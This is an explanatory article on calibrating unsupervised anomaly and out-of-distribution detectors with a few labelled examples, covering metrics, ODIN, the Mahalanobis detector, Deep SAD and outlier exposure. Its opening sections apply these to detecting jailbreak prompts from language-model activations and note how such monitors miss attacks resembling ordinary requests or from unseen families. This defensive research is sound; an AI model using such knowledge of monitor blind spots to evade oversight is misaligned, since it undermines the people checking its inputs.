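# Calibrating unsupervised detectors with a few out-of-distribution examples, and how close they come to supervised performance

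## What an unsupervised detector lacks, and what labelled examples can supply

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart from a normal pattern, such as a fraudulent card payment or a faulty part on a production line. Most methods learn only from normal data, which are usually plentiful, because anomalies are rare, expensive to label and unlike one another. An unsupervised detector, also called a one-class detector, learns from normal examples and then gives each new input an anomaly score, which rises as the input departs further from those examples.

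Researchers have recently applied the idea to the safety of large language models. The normal data are safe prompts or responses, and the anomalies include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. The usual detector is supervised, meaning a classifier trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe inputs. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) give the main reason for wanting an alternative: new attacks and categories of harm keep appearing, and a classifier trained on past attacks may generalise poorly to them.

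A compromise between the two is to fit the detector to safe data and then adjust it with a few labelled examples, either unsafe ones or harmless ones of an unfamiliar kind. In some experiments, this makes an unsupervised detector perform as well as a supervised one. How impressive that result is depends on what the labelled examples did, and judging that requires knowing how such a detector works and what it cannot learn from safe data.

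### A simple anomaly score

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, count the Mahalanobis distance among the most basic approaches. It measures how far an input lies from the average of the safe data, taking into account how the safe data spread:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the input, μ is the mean of x over the safe examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix of x over those examples, which shows how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a language model, x is typically a list of activations, the internal values the network computes as it processes text. A model with eight billion parameters may have about 4,000 activations at a single layer.

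Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and that across the safe data each number has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.11 for (2, 2) and 6.32 for (2, −2), because safe inputs often have two high values together and almost never have one high and one low.

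Besides a score, a detector needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an input. If the safe data in this example follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, 5% of them have a distance above 2.45. With a threshold of 2.45, the detector lets (2, 2) pass and flags (2, −2).

### Measuring a detector

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe inputs that the detector flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of unsafe inputs that it flags, and the miss rate is 1 − TPR. Both FPR and TPR fall as the threshold rises, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. "TPR at 5% FPR" is a common way to report both.

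In a toy test, four safe inputs score 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.3, and three attacks score 1.2, 2.0 and 6.3. A threshold of 2.1 flags one safe input and one attack, for an FPR of 25% and a TPR of 33%. A threshold of 1.1 flags two safe inputs and all three attacks.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The toy test has twelve pairs of an attack and a safe input, and the attack scores higher in nine of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC also depends on which safe and unsafe inputs are in the test, so harder safe inputs can lower it even if the detector stays the same.

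A detector can also have a high AUROC and still be useless. If every attack scores higher than exactly 94% of safe inputs, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that keeps the FPR at 5% misses every attack. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, call this an operating-point failure and distinguish it from a ranking failure, in which the attacks do not score above the safe inputs. Raising the FPR to slightly over 6% would catch every attack in this example, but such a small increase would not fix a ranking failure.

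Another metric, the FPR at 95% TPR, is the share of safe inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unsafe ones. In the toy test, that is half of the safe inputs. The name causes some confusion because papers on images often use "positive" for the normal class. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), for example, the FPR at 95% TPR is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. With unsafe or foreign inputs as the positives, that quantity is the miss rate at 5% FPR.

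### What safe data cannot tell

Safe examples alone are enough to control the FPR. A developer can hold some out when fitting the detector, then set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed.

Unlike the FPR, the miss rate can't be estimated from safe data alone, because it depends on where the attacks fall. In the two-number example with its threshold of 2.45, the detector catches nearly all attacks if they cluster tightly around (2, −2). It misses nearly all of them if they cluster around (0.5, 0.5), where the distance is only 0.53. The safe data, the threshold and the FPR are the same in both cases. Ruff and colleagues describe this difficulty in terms of a ball drawn around the normal data. A large enough ball gives no false alarms, and the hard part is to keep it from enclosing the anomalies too.

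One-class methods get around this by making an assumption. Several well-known ones implicitly assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs, in which case the tightest boundary around the safe data is also the best one. That may be reasonable for broken machinery, but it is much less so for an attacker, who can write a prompt to resemble an ordinary request.

Theory partly supports this pessimism. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those drawn from a different source than the training data. It also gives conditions under which learning becomes possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds a "no free lunch" theorem: if the normal and OOD distributions can vary freely enough, no detector does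 uniformly well against all of them. A detector therefore needs some source of information that restricts where the OOD data can lie. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how accurately a detector recovers the shape of the safe data, but they treat separating safe from unsafe inputs as a further question that depends on the unsafe distribution.

The threshold controls the FPR only if the safe inputs seen in use resemble the safe examples used to set it. A detector fitted to mathematics problems and coding tasks may give a high score to benign OOD data, such as a harmless request for a poem, because it is unusual. The realized FPR, measured on new inputs, can then be far above the intended 5%. Conformal methods give the threshold rule a formal guarantee, but they also require the calibration data and later safe inputs to be alike in a precise sense.

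### Three uses for labelled examples

Calibration data are labelled examples used after the detector has learned from the safe data. They can be introduced in three places, with quite different effects.

The most modest use of labelled examples is to set the threshold, which leaves the detector's scores unchanged. With labelled attacks, the operator can estimate the TPR at each possible threshold and choose one based on the share of attacks missed at a given FPR. Labelled benign OOD examples show how many false alarms an unfamiliar but harmless kind of input will cause.

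Designers can also use labelled examples to choose hyperparameters, the settings that fitting does not determine, such as the layer from which to read activations. Another hyperparameter is λ, a constant that engineers add to the diagonal of Σ before inverting it for the Mahalanobis distance, to keep the calculation stable. With λ = 0 in the example above, the input (2, −2) scores 6.32 and the input (3, 3) scores 3.16. With λ = 2 the scores become 1.91 and 2.18, which reverses their order. The choice of λ therefore affects which inputs the detector ranks as most suspicious. A designer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best AUROC has used labelled unsafe inputs, because computing an AUROC requires them. Chen and colleagues selected the settings of their detectors and baselines by AUROC. This practice is common, so a detector described as unsupervised may already depend on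 labels before any declared calibration begins.

The most powerful use of labelled examples is to change the detector's scores directly. One way is to rescale the scores differently for different clusters of similar inputs, as Chen and colleagues do. Another is to retrain the detector with the labelled examples included. Ruff and colleagues describe a general method for this, which they call semi-supervised. Its training objective has one term that penalises high scores on the presumed-normal data and another that penalises mistakes on the labelled examples. As the labelled share grows and comes to represent the attacks fully, the method becomes ordinary supervised classification.

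AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Moving a single threshold therefore doesn't change it, and neither does applying the same strictly increasing transformation to every score, such as doubling them, taking logarithms or converting them to probabilities with one common formula. AUROC is an average over pairs of one attack and one safe input, and these transformations preserve the order within each pair. (A transformation that merely never decreases can change the AUROC slightly by turning distinct scores into ties.) TPR at a fixed FPR also stays the same under a strictly increasing transformation, because the threshold moves along with the scores.

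To see the contrast with a rescaling that differs between groups, suppose the seven inputs of the toy test fall into two groups, A and B.

| Input | Group | Original score | All scores squared | Group A doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Safe | B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Attack | A | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.4 |
| Safe | B | 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Attack | A | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Safe | B | 2.3 | 5.29 | 2.3 |
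| Attack | B | 6.3 | 39.69 | 6.3 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Squaring the scores changes every number except one but does not improve the ranking. Doubling the scores in group A lifts both of its attacks above all the safe inputs and makes the ranking perfect, whereas doubling those in group B would have lowered the AUROC to 0.54. We need the labels to know which group to double, so the improvement comes from the information they supply. It will carry over to new inputs only if attacks continue to fall into group A.

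So if a published calibration method raised the AUROC on a fixed test set, it did more than set one threshold or apply one common rescaling. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting imperfect measurements, similarly concludes that when a score ranks inputs badly, the remedy is retraining, new features or a different model, and that applying an increasing function to the score afterwards won't help.

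### How much a small sample can settle

Suppose an operator has 200 safe examples and sets the threshold so that 5% of them, ten examples, score above it. Another 200 drawn from the same source would have put the threshold somewhere else. The standard error of the resulting FPR is approximately

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, so a realized rate anywhere from 2% to 8% would be unremarkable. Tehabsim and colleagues, who set thresholds on 200 prompts in just this way, treated a realized rate as evidence of a real problem only above about 9%. That is a little more generous than the formula suggests, presumably because they also had to measure the realized rate on a finite sample. Cutting the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 1,900 safe examples. This is rarely an obstacle, since safe text is cheap.

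Labelled attacks are scarce, so estimates of a detector's miss rate are imprecise. If a detector catches 27 of 30 labelled attacks, the estimated miss rate is 10%, with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%, which covers both a very good detector and a rather poor one. Even catching all 30 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. These calculations assume that the 30 attacks are independent draws from the attacks the detector will face. Testing on 30 rewordings of one jailbreak shows a good deal about how well the detector catches that jailbreak but very little about how well it catches others. Using the same 30 attacks to choose among dozens of settings adds a further error, because the best-scoring setting will have won partly by luck and its score will overstate its performance on new attacks.

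Small errors in the FPR matter because attacks are usually a tiny fraction of traffic. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% will flag 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts, along with 999 of the 99,900 safe prompts. About 8% of the flagged prompts are then attacks. With the same TPR, that share drops below 2% at an FPR of 5%, the figure most often reported in research, and rises to about 47% at an FPR of 0.1%. AUROC does not reflect this effect because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

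### Four questions for each experiment

Claims that a few labels bring an unsupervised detector up to supervised performance differ greatly in what they establish. Readers can compare them by asking four questions.

Labels used only to set a threshold do not change the detector's ranking of inputs, which comes from the safe data, but using labels to rescale scores by group or to train the detector adds information about attacks. Labels used to choose hyperparameters also add such information, even if a paper does not draw attention to them.

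Readers can't tell from a percentage alone how many labelled examples a detector used. One percent of 300 attacks is three examples, while one percent of 300,000 is 3,000, which is enough to train a respectable classifier.

How close a calibrated detector comes to supervised performance depends on which supervised classifier it is compared with. A classifier trained on thousands of attacks of the same kinds as the test attacks is a demanding standard. A classifier trained on only the same small labelled sample is a more relevant comparison for somebody deciding how to use that sample. If it performs as well as the calibrated detector, the labels may explain the performance attributed to the unsupervised method.

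If researchers randomly split one collection of attacks into calibration and test sets, every attack family (a group of attacks produced by the same method) will probably appear in both. The test then measures how well the detector recognises attacks from families it was calibrated on. The original argument for unsupervised detection was about attacks that nobody has labelled yet, and testing for those requires keeping whole families out of the calibration data.

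## Image detectors tuned on the outliers they were tested against: ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

The reported performance of two early and influential image detectors depended partly on labelled outliers. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object assigns every picture to one of the ten, even if the picture shows something else. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed what became the standard baseline for detecting such outliers, which flags a picture if the classifier's highest class probability is low. This baseline needs no example outliers, but it fails to detect many of the outliers it is tested on.

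### ODIN, 2017

In June 2017, Liang and colleagues published ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), which improves on the baseline without retraining the classifier. It changes the confidence score in two ways, each with a setting that somebody must choose.

The classifier computes a number fᵢ(x), called a logit, for each class i and converts the logits into probabilities. ODIN divides them by a constant T, the temperature, before the conversion:

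S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

An ordinary classifier uses a temperature of T = 1. Suppose a three-class network gives a picture of a dog the logits 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 1 for truck, and gives a foreign picture 6, 4 and 4. At T = 1 the dog scores 0.73 and the foreign picture 0.79, so the foreign picture looks more normal. At T = 10 the scores are 0.43 and 0.38, which is the right order. Liang and colleagues explain the effect in much this way. Normal images often closely resemble a second class, as dogs resemble cats, and this lowers their top probability. At a high temperature, the score depends mainly on how far the top logit is above the average of the others. Changing the temperature can therefore reorder the inputs, unlike applying the same rescaling to every finished score.

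The other change is a small alteration to the picture itself:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ log S measures how the log of the confidence S changes with each pixel value. ODIN shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the confidence, then scores the altered image x̃. For small ε, the log of the confidence rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for normal images, so the shift raises their confidence more and widens the gap between them and outliers. A large ε makes the approximation inaccurate and can make detection worse.

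To choose the settings, they tried 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. For each outlier dataset, they used 1,000 images to pick the combination with the lowest miss rate at a 5% FPR, then tested on the rest. The normal images came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. With a DenseNet network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut the miss rate on cropped TinyImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped less with harder outliers. When the researchers trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 categories and used the other 20 as outliers, the miss rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, even though the tuning images came from those same 20 categories.

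Liang and colleagues did test ODIN with tuning outliers that differed from the test outliers. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning gave T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014 on six of the seven outlier datasets, including two made of random noise, so it made no difference which of the six they used. The seventh, cropped images from the LSUN scene collection, gave ε = 0. That setting raised the miss rate on resized TinyImageNet images from 7.5% to 14.9%, still well below the baseline's 40.7%. They concluded that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter. They also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and found that results stabilised above about 1,000.

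### The Mahalanobis detector, 2018

A year later, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the classifier's confidence with the Mahalanobis distance. They measured the distance to the nearest class instead of to a single overall mean, and did so at several layers of the network. The score at layer ℓ is

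M_ℓ(x) = max_c −(f_ℓ(x) − μ_{ℓ,c})ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − μ_{ℓ,c})

where f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations at that layer, μ_{ℓ,c} is their mean over training images of class c, and Σ_ℓ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The score is zero at the centre of a class and becomes more negative further away. All of this comes from normal images.

Lee and colleagues used outliers to combine the layers. The final score is the weighted sum Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), and they fitted the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression, a simple linear classifier trained to separate normal images from foreign ones. For each pairing of a normal and a foreign dataset, they used 1,000 images of each kind to fit the weights and to choose the size of an ODIN-style perturbation.

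These additions made a large difference in an experiment with a ResNet, another type of network. The normal images came from CIFAR-10 and the foreign ones from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At a 5% FPR, the distance at the final layer caught 54.5% of the foreign images, while tuned ODIN caught 86.6%. With the weighted layers, the Mahalanobis detector caught 91.5%, and adding the perturbation raised that to 96.4%. Some of the gain probably came from reading more layers, which adds information regardless of the weights. But the part of the detector that Lee and colleagues fitted to normal data alone did not beat ODIN here.

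They repeated the tuning with adversarial examples because a developer may have no real outliers to tune on. They made these examples by altering normal images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the classifier err. This requires no knowledge of what outliers will turn up. The table gives the percentage of foreign images caught at a 5% FPR in five of the 18 combinations they tested.

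| Network and normal data | Foreign images | ODIN, tuned on test outliers | ODIN, tuned on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2 | 70.5 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.2 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
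| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

Lee and colleagues wrote that their detector maintained its performance without real outliers. This is true in the second row, but in the fourth the detector loses 50 percentage points. ODIN does even worse there, catching 12.2%, which is less than the untuned baseline's 20.3%. They also reported that their detector, tuned on adversarial images, outperformed ODIN tuned on real outliers. By this measure it did so in 15 of the 18 combinations, and all three exceptions had SVHN as the foreign data. These results suggest that the choice of tuning images matters.

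The same paper contains an early test of whether calibration transfers between attack families. The layer weights of an adversarial-image detector were fitted on FGSM examples, and the detector was then tested on three other attacks. For the DenseNet classifiers, its AUROC was never more than 0.02 below that of a detector fitted on the attack being tested. For a ResNet trained on SVHN, however, the AUROC against the DeepFool attack fell from 0.957 to 0.722, so transfer depended on the network as well as the attack.

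### A third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little argued in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (September 2018) that the usual tests were too easy because the test outliers came from the same source as the tuning outliers. Their alternative, OD-test, uses three datasets. The detector learns what is normal from the first, fits its threshold and other settings on outliers from the second, and is tested on outliers from the third. They ran each method on all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets and compared the results with those from 46 conventional pairings. The datasets ranged from handwritten digits to colour photographs, and the outliers included random noise. Normal images and outliers had equal weight, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

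The comparison included a fully supervised detector, a neural network trained to separate the normal images from the tuning outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets but averaged 68% accuracy on a third dataset. The more freedom a method had to fit the tuning outliers, the more the conventional test generally overstated its accuracy. ODIN, with only a temperature, a perturbation size and a threshold to set, did best on high-dimensional images, but its average accuracy there was still below 80%, and the methods as a group fell between 60% and 78%.

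Liang and colleagues' check gave a more reassuring result partly because the two tests measured different things. Liang and colleagues set the threshold using normal images, so changing the tuning outliers could affect only the temperature and perturbation. Shafaei and colleagues also fitted the threshold on the tuning outliers. If those outliers are very unlike the normal data, a wide range of thresholds separates the two, and the one chosen may work badly for subtler outliers. Some of the errors in OD-test may therefore come from a poor threshold rather than a poor ranking, but the average accuracies don't distinguish between these causes.

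Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, tuned neither detector on outliers. They fixed ODIN's temperature at 1,000 and gave every layer of the Mahalanobis detector the same weight. They chose the perturbation size ε from six values, taking the one that most increased average confidence on normal validation images. They reasoned that a setting that raises normal scores a great deal should also separate them from outlier scores, which tend to rise less.

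Removing the outliers from tuning had uneven effects. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, the share of outliers that ODIN caught at a 5% FPR fell from 86.2% to 48.7%, while the Mahalanobis detector's share barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the Mahalanobis detector's share fell from 82.5% to 43.3%. ODIN improved without the outliers in two of the six comparisons. Differences between the networks or the search ranges may explain those improvements, and the comparisons are only approximate, because Hsu and colleagues copied the tuned figures from the earlier Mahalanobis paper.

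They also proposed a new detector that trains the classifier differently. Each logit becomes a ratio, fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x)/g(x). The denominator is meant to reflect whether the picture belongs to the training distribution, and the numerator how well it fits class i within that distribution. The largest hᵢ(x) serves as the confidence score. Without using any foreign images, the version they recommended beat both tuned detectors in five of the six comparisons. However, it requires retraining the classifier, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered classification accuracy by one to three percentage points. The advantage also didn't hold for every kind of outlier. With photographs of 173 kinds of object as the normal data and photographs of 172 other kinds as the foreign data, the new detector had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.751 for the original baseline and 0.536, close to chance, for the untuned Mahalanobis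 detector.

### Why choosing settings counts as supervision

ODIN is supervised in a limited sense, because its search over 210 combinations of two settings used labelled outliers to find the best one. Chen and colleagues later also used labelled outliers when they selected their language-model detectors' settings by AUROC. No outlier changed the weights of ODIN's classifier, whereas some later methods train on outliers directly. The Mahalanobis detector is a clearer case, because it sets its layer weights by logistic regression, a standard supervised method. Hsu and colleagues use the word "supervision" for the label that marks an image as normal or an outlier.

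This tuning differs from full supervision in how much the labels can determine. Choosing among 210 combinations of settings uses less than eight bits of information, while training a neural network on labelled outliers can adjust millions of weights. This fits the pattern in OD-test, where flexible methods overfitted most. The labels still made a considerable difference. In the worst case in the table above, ODIN's detection rate on the same network was 62.7% with one way of choosing its settings and 12.2% with another.

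This sensitivity also occurs outside image detection. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a tenfold difference in the performance of the local outlier factor, a widely used method, depending on how many neighbours it compares each point with. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) lists how researchers select hyperparameters, including whether the validation data contain anomalies, among the main reasons why comparisons of detectors disagree.

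### Selection without labels

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested whether detector settings can be chosen well without labelled outliers. They ran eight detection algorithms with many different settings to produce 297 candidates. They then had seven selection strategies each pick one candidate for each of 39 datasets, using the data and the candidates' scores but no labels.

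Three of them came from earlier work on this problem. One picks the candidate whose scores fall into two compact, well-separated clusters. None of the three did significantly better than picking a candidate at random. The other four strategies, which Ma and colleagues adapted from other fields, are based on agreement between candidates, on the theory that good detectors resemble one another while bad ones go wrong in different ways. These did significantly better than random choice, but not significantly better than an isolation forest with random settings. An isolation forest measures how few random splits of the data it takes to separate a point from the rest. In average precision, a measure of ranking for which higher is better, random choice scored 0.342, the isolation forest 0.399 and the best strategy 0.404. Training 297 detectors for so small a gain makes no practical sense. The isolation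 forest was only about as good as the 84th-best candidate on each dataset, so a better strategy could have gained much more.

In *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, presented at a workshop in August 2021, Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues argued for using a small labelled validation set. They observed that researchers usually either leave every detector at its default settings or report its best result over all settings. The defaults underrate detectors that need tuning, and may have been chosen using the same datasets as the test. Reporting the best result amounts to tuning on the test set. They believed a practitioner would label a few examples and tune on those, so a fair comparison should do the same and measure performance on the rest of the data. They tried this with six detectors on 16 datasets and found that the selection method changed which detectors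 performed best.

They also derived a minimum size for the validation set, based on how often a random detector would match a given AUROC by luck. For a set of V examples of which a fraction γ are anomalies, the AUROC of a random detector has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of approximately

(V + 1) / (12 γ (1 − γ) V²)

If 5% of the examples are anomalies, 54 examples (about three anomalies) are enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.8 from chance at the 5% level. An AUROC of 0.6 requires 476 examples (about 24 anomalies). Telling a good setting from a slightly better one takes more data than telling it from chance, and the formula is only rough when there are three anomalies. Soenen and colleagues found that a relatively small validation set was enough for most of their detectors. The exception was the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. According to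 *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, a later comparison that summarises their results, it came last unless it had a substantially larger validation set than the others.

The argument for a small validation set is convincing when the labelled anomalies come from the same source as later ones, as they did in Soenen and colleagues' experiments and would in a factory that expects the same faults next month. OD-test addressed the case where later outliers come from a different source.

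### Validation outliers in current benchmarks

Benchmark designers have since compromised by allowing tuning on outliers but supplying a separate set for it. The most widely used image benchmark is OpenOOD. Its expanded version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), covers nearly 40 methods on the large ImageNet-1K collection. OpenOOD divides its test outliers into near ones, which are unseen categories similar to the normal ones, and far ones, such as house numbers or textures for a classifier of everyday objects, according to *Towards Open World Detection* (2025). A medical counterpart, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), lists the settings searched for every detector. For ODIN, these are four temperatures and two perturbation sizes, which give eight combinations instead of the original 210.

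Two papers from 2026 follow these rules and describe them openly. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* uses the official procedures and validation outliers of OpenOOD, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444, an industrial benchmark. It repeats the search for each benchmark because most detectors were originally tuned on everyday photographs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that earlier studies sometimes tuned on test samples, and it allows no category to appear in both the validation and test outliers. It holds out 1,000 normal images for validation on CIFAR and 5,000 on ImageNet.

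This prevents the most direct form of leakage, but separate categories are a weaker safeguard than separate sources. Two sets of photographs with no category in common can still share a camera style, a resolution or a method of cropping, and a detector can respond to any of these. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, cropped pictures needed different settings from resized pictures in the same collection.

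Some researchers still want to tune detectors without real outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) notes that nobody had formally treated this problem before, although earlier papers had used substitutes such as random noise and FGSM images. Its method repeatedly draws simulated normal and outlier sets and tunes the detector on them. It also notes that the older substitutes have settings of their own, such as the strength of the adversarial change, which a developer has no obvious way to choose without real outliers.

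## How much a few labelled anomalies add: Deep SAD, outlier exposure and ADBench

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector used outliers only after training, to adjust a few settings or layer weights. Other researchers trained the detector on labelled anomalies, which can change the features it uses to compute its score. This gives the labels much more influence, and in some experiments a few dozen of them produced most of the benefit.

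### Deep SAD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, started from Deep SVDD, an unsupervised detector that trains a neural network φ to map normal examples close to a fixed point c. The anomaly score of an input x is the distance from φ(x) to c. Their method, Deep SAD, adds labelled examples to the training loss. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

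1/(n + m) · [ Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²)^ỹⱼ ]

The n examples xᵢ are unlabelled and presumed mostly normal, and the m examples x̃ⱼ have labels. The constant η weights the labelled examples and is 1 in the main experiments. The label ỹⱼ is +1 for a normal example and −1 for an anomaly, so a normal example adds its squared distance from the centre to the sum, and an anomaly adds the reciprocal of its squared distance. An anomaly at distance 0.5 adds 4, one at distance 2 adds 0.25, and one at distance 4 adds only 0.06. Training therefore has a strong effect on anomalies near the centre and little effect on those already far away. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance instead, but the loss then falls without limit as anomalies move outward, and training diverged.

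An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between the normal examples and the known anomalies, and an unfamiliar anomaly may fall on either side of it. Deep SAD still gathers the normal data into a compact region, and anomalies may lie anywhere outside. The labels affect the scores only by changing what the network learns in training. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026), which extends a statistical test from Deep SVDD to Deep SAD, notes that the two methods use the same scoring rule after training.

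Ruff and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with one category as normal and the other nine as anomalies. They drew all the labelled anomalies from a single category but tested on all nine, so eight kinds of anomaly were new in the test. The table gives the average AUROC over 90 pairings of a normal category with a labelled one. The percentages are shares of the whole training set, which includes 5,000 normal images. The supervised classifier used a similar network and the same training images.

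| Labelled share | Labelled anomalies | Deep SAD | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.609 | – |
| 1% | 51 | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 263 | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| 10% | 556 | 0.798 | 0.677 |
| 20% | 1,250 | 0.819 | 0.805 |

The first 51 labels account for more than half of the improvement. With 51 labels, the classifier did worse than Deep SVDD did without any. It came close to Deep SAD only with 1,250 labels.

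The gains were smaller on easier images. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a 1% label share raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.964, and further labels added almost nothing. On Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing, even a 20% share raised it only from 0.892 to 0.910. A one-class support vector machine trained without anomalies reached 0.928 there, better than Deep SAD at any label share. But Ruff and colleagues deliberately gave this baseline an advantage by choosing its settings to maximise AUROC on a tenth of the test set. That tenth contained about 1,000 labelled images, most of them anomalies, so the "unsupervised" baseline used far more labels than Deep SAD did at 1%.

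In another experiment, labelled anomalies made up 5% of the training set, and 10% of the unlabelled images were also anomalies. Taking the labelled anomalies from five categories instead of one also raised Deep SAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10, from 0.718 to 0.804, with the same number of labels. Part of this rise must come from the test, which then contained four unfamiliar categories instead of eight. The supervised classifier rose almost to Deep SAD's level on MNIST (0.969 against 0.973), but stayed at about 0.61 on CIFAR-10.

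*Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) reports that Deep SAD fell short of its original results when the anomalies came from several categories, and that a new method outperformed it on CIFAR-10, though not on MNIST. Differences in the number of anomalies hidden in the unlabelled data may explain some of this. In Ruff and colleagues' own tests, Deep SAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.779 to 0.685 when the share of anomalies in the unlabelled data rose from zero to 20%.

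### Random pictures as anomalies

Deep SAD needs examples that somebody has recognised as anomalies. For photographs there is a cheaper source, since the internet is full of pictures of other things. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on such pictures. Outlier exposure minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + λ · L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y)

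over normal examples x and outliers x′. Here f is the model, L is its original loss, y is the label of x, and λ sets the weight of the outlier term. For classifiers, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the outlier term pushes the model to give every class the same probability. Suppose there are ten classes and the penalty is the cross-entropy with equal probabilities. An outlier that gets a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others costs 4.15, and the minimum, with 0.1 for every class, is 2.30. The classifier thus learns not to be confident about outliers, which is just what the highest-probability baseline requires.

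Hendrycks and colleagues kept the training outliers separate from the test outliers and found that what the detector learned generalised to kinds of outliers it had not seen. Many later detectors used tens of thousands of training outliers, on the assumption that representing everything that is not normal requires a huge collection.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, tested that assumption by reducing the number of outliers. They again took one category as normal and drew random outliers from large image collections, excluding the test categories. They compared an ordinary classifier, trained to separate normal images from outliers, with hypersphere classification, a variant of Deep SAD that also pulls normal images towards a centre.

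With all the outliers available, the two methods were nearly equal. On ImageNet-30, a set of 30 categories of larger photographs, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.977 and hypersphere classification 0.973, against 0.916 for the best earlier unsupervised detector. The classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat that result. Hypersphere classification was better only with fewer than eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and fewer than about 32 on ImageNet-30.

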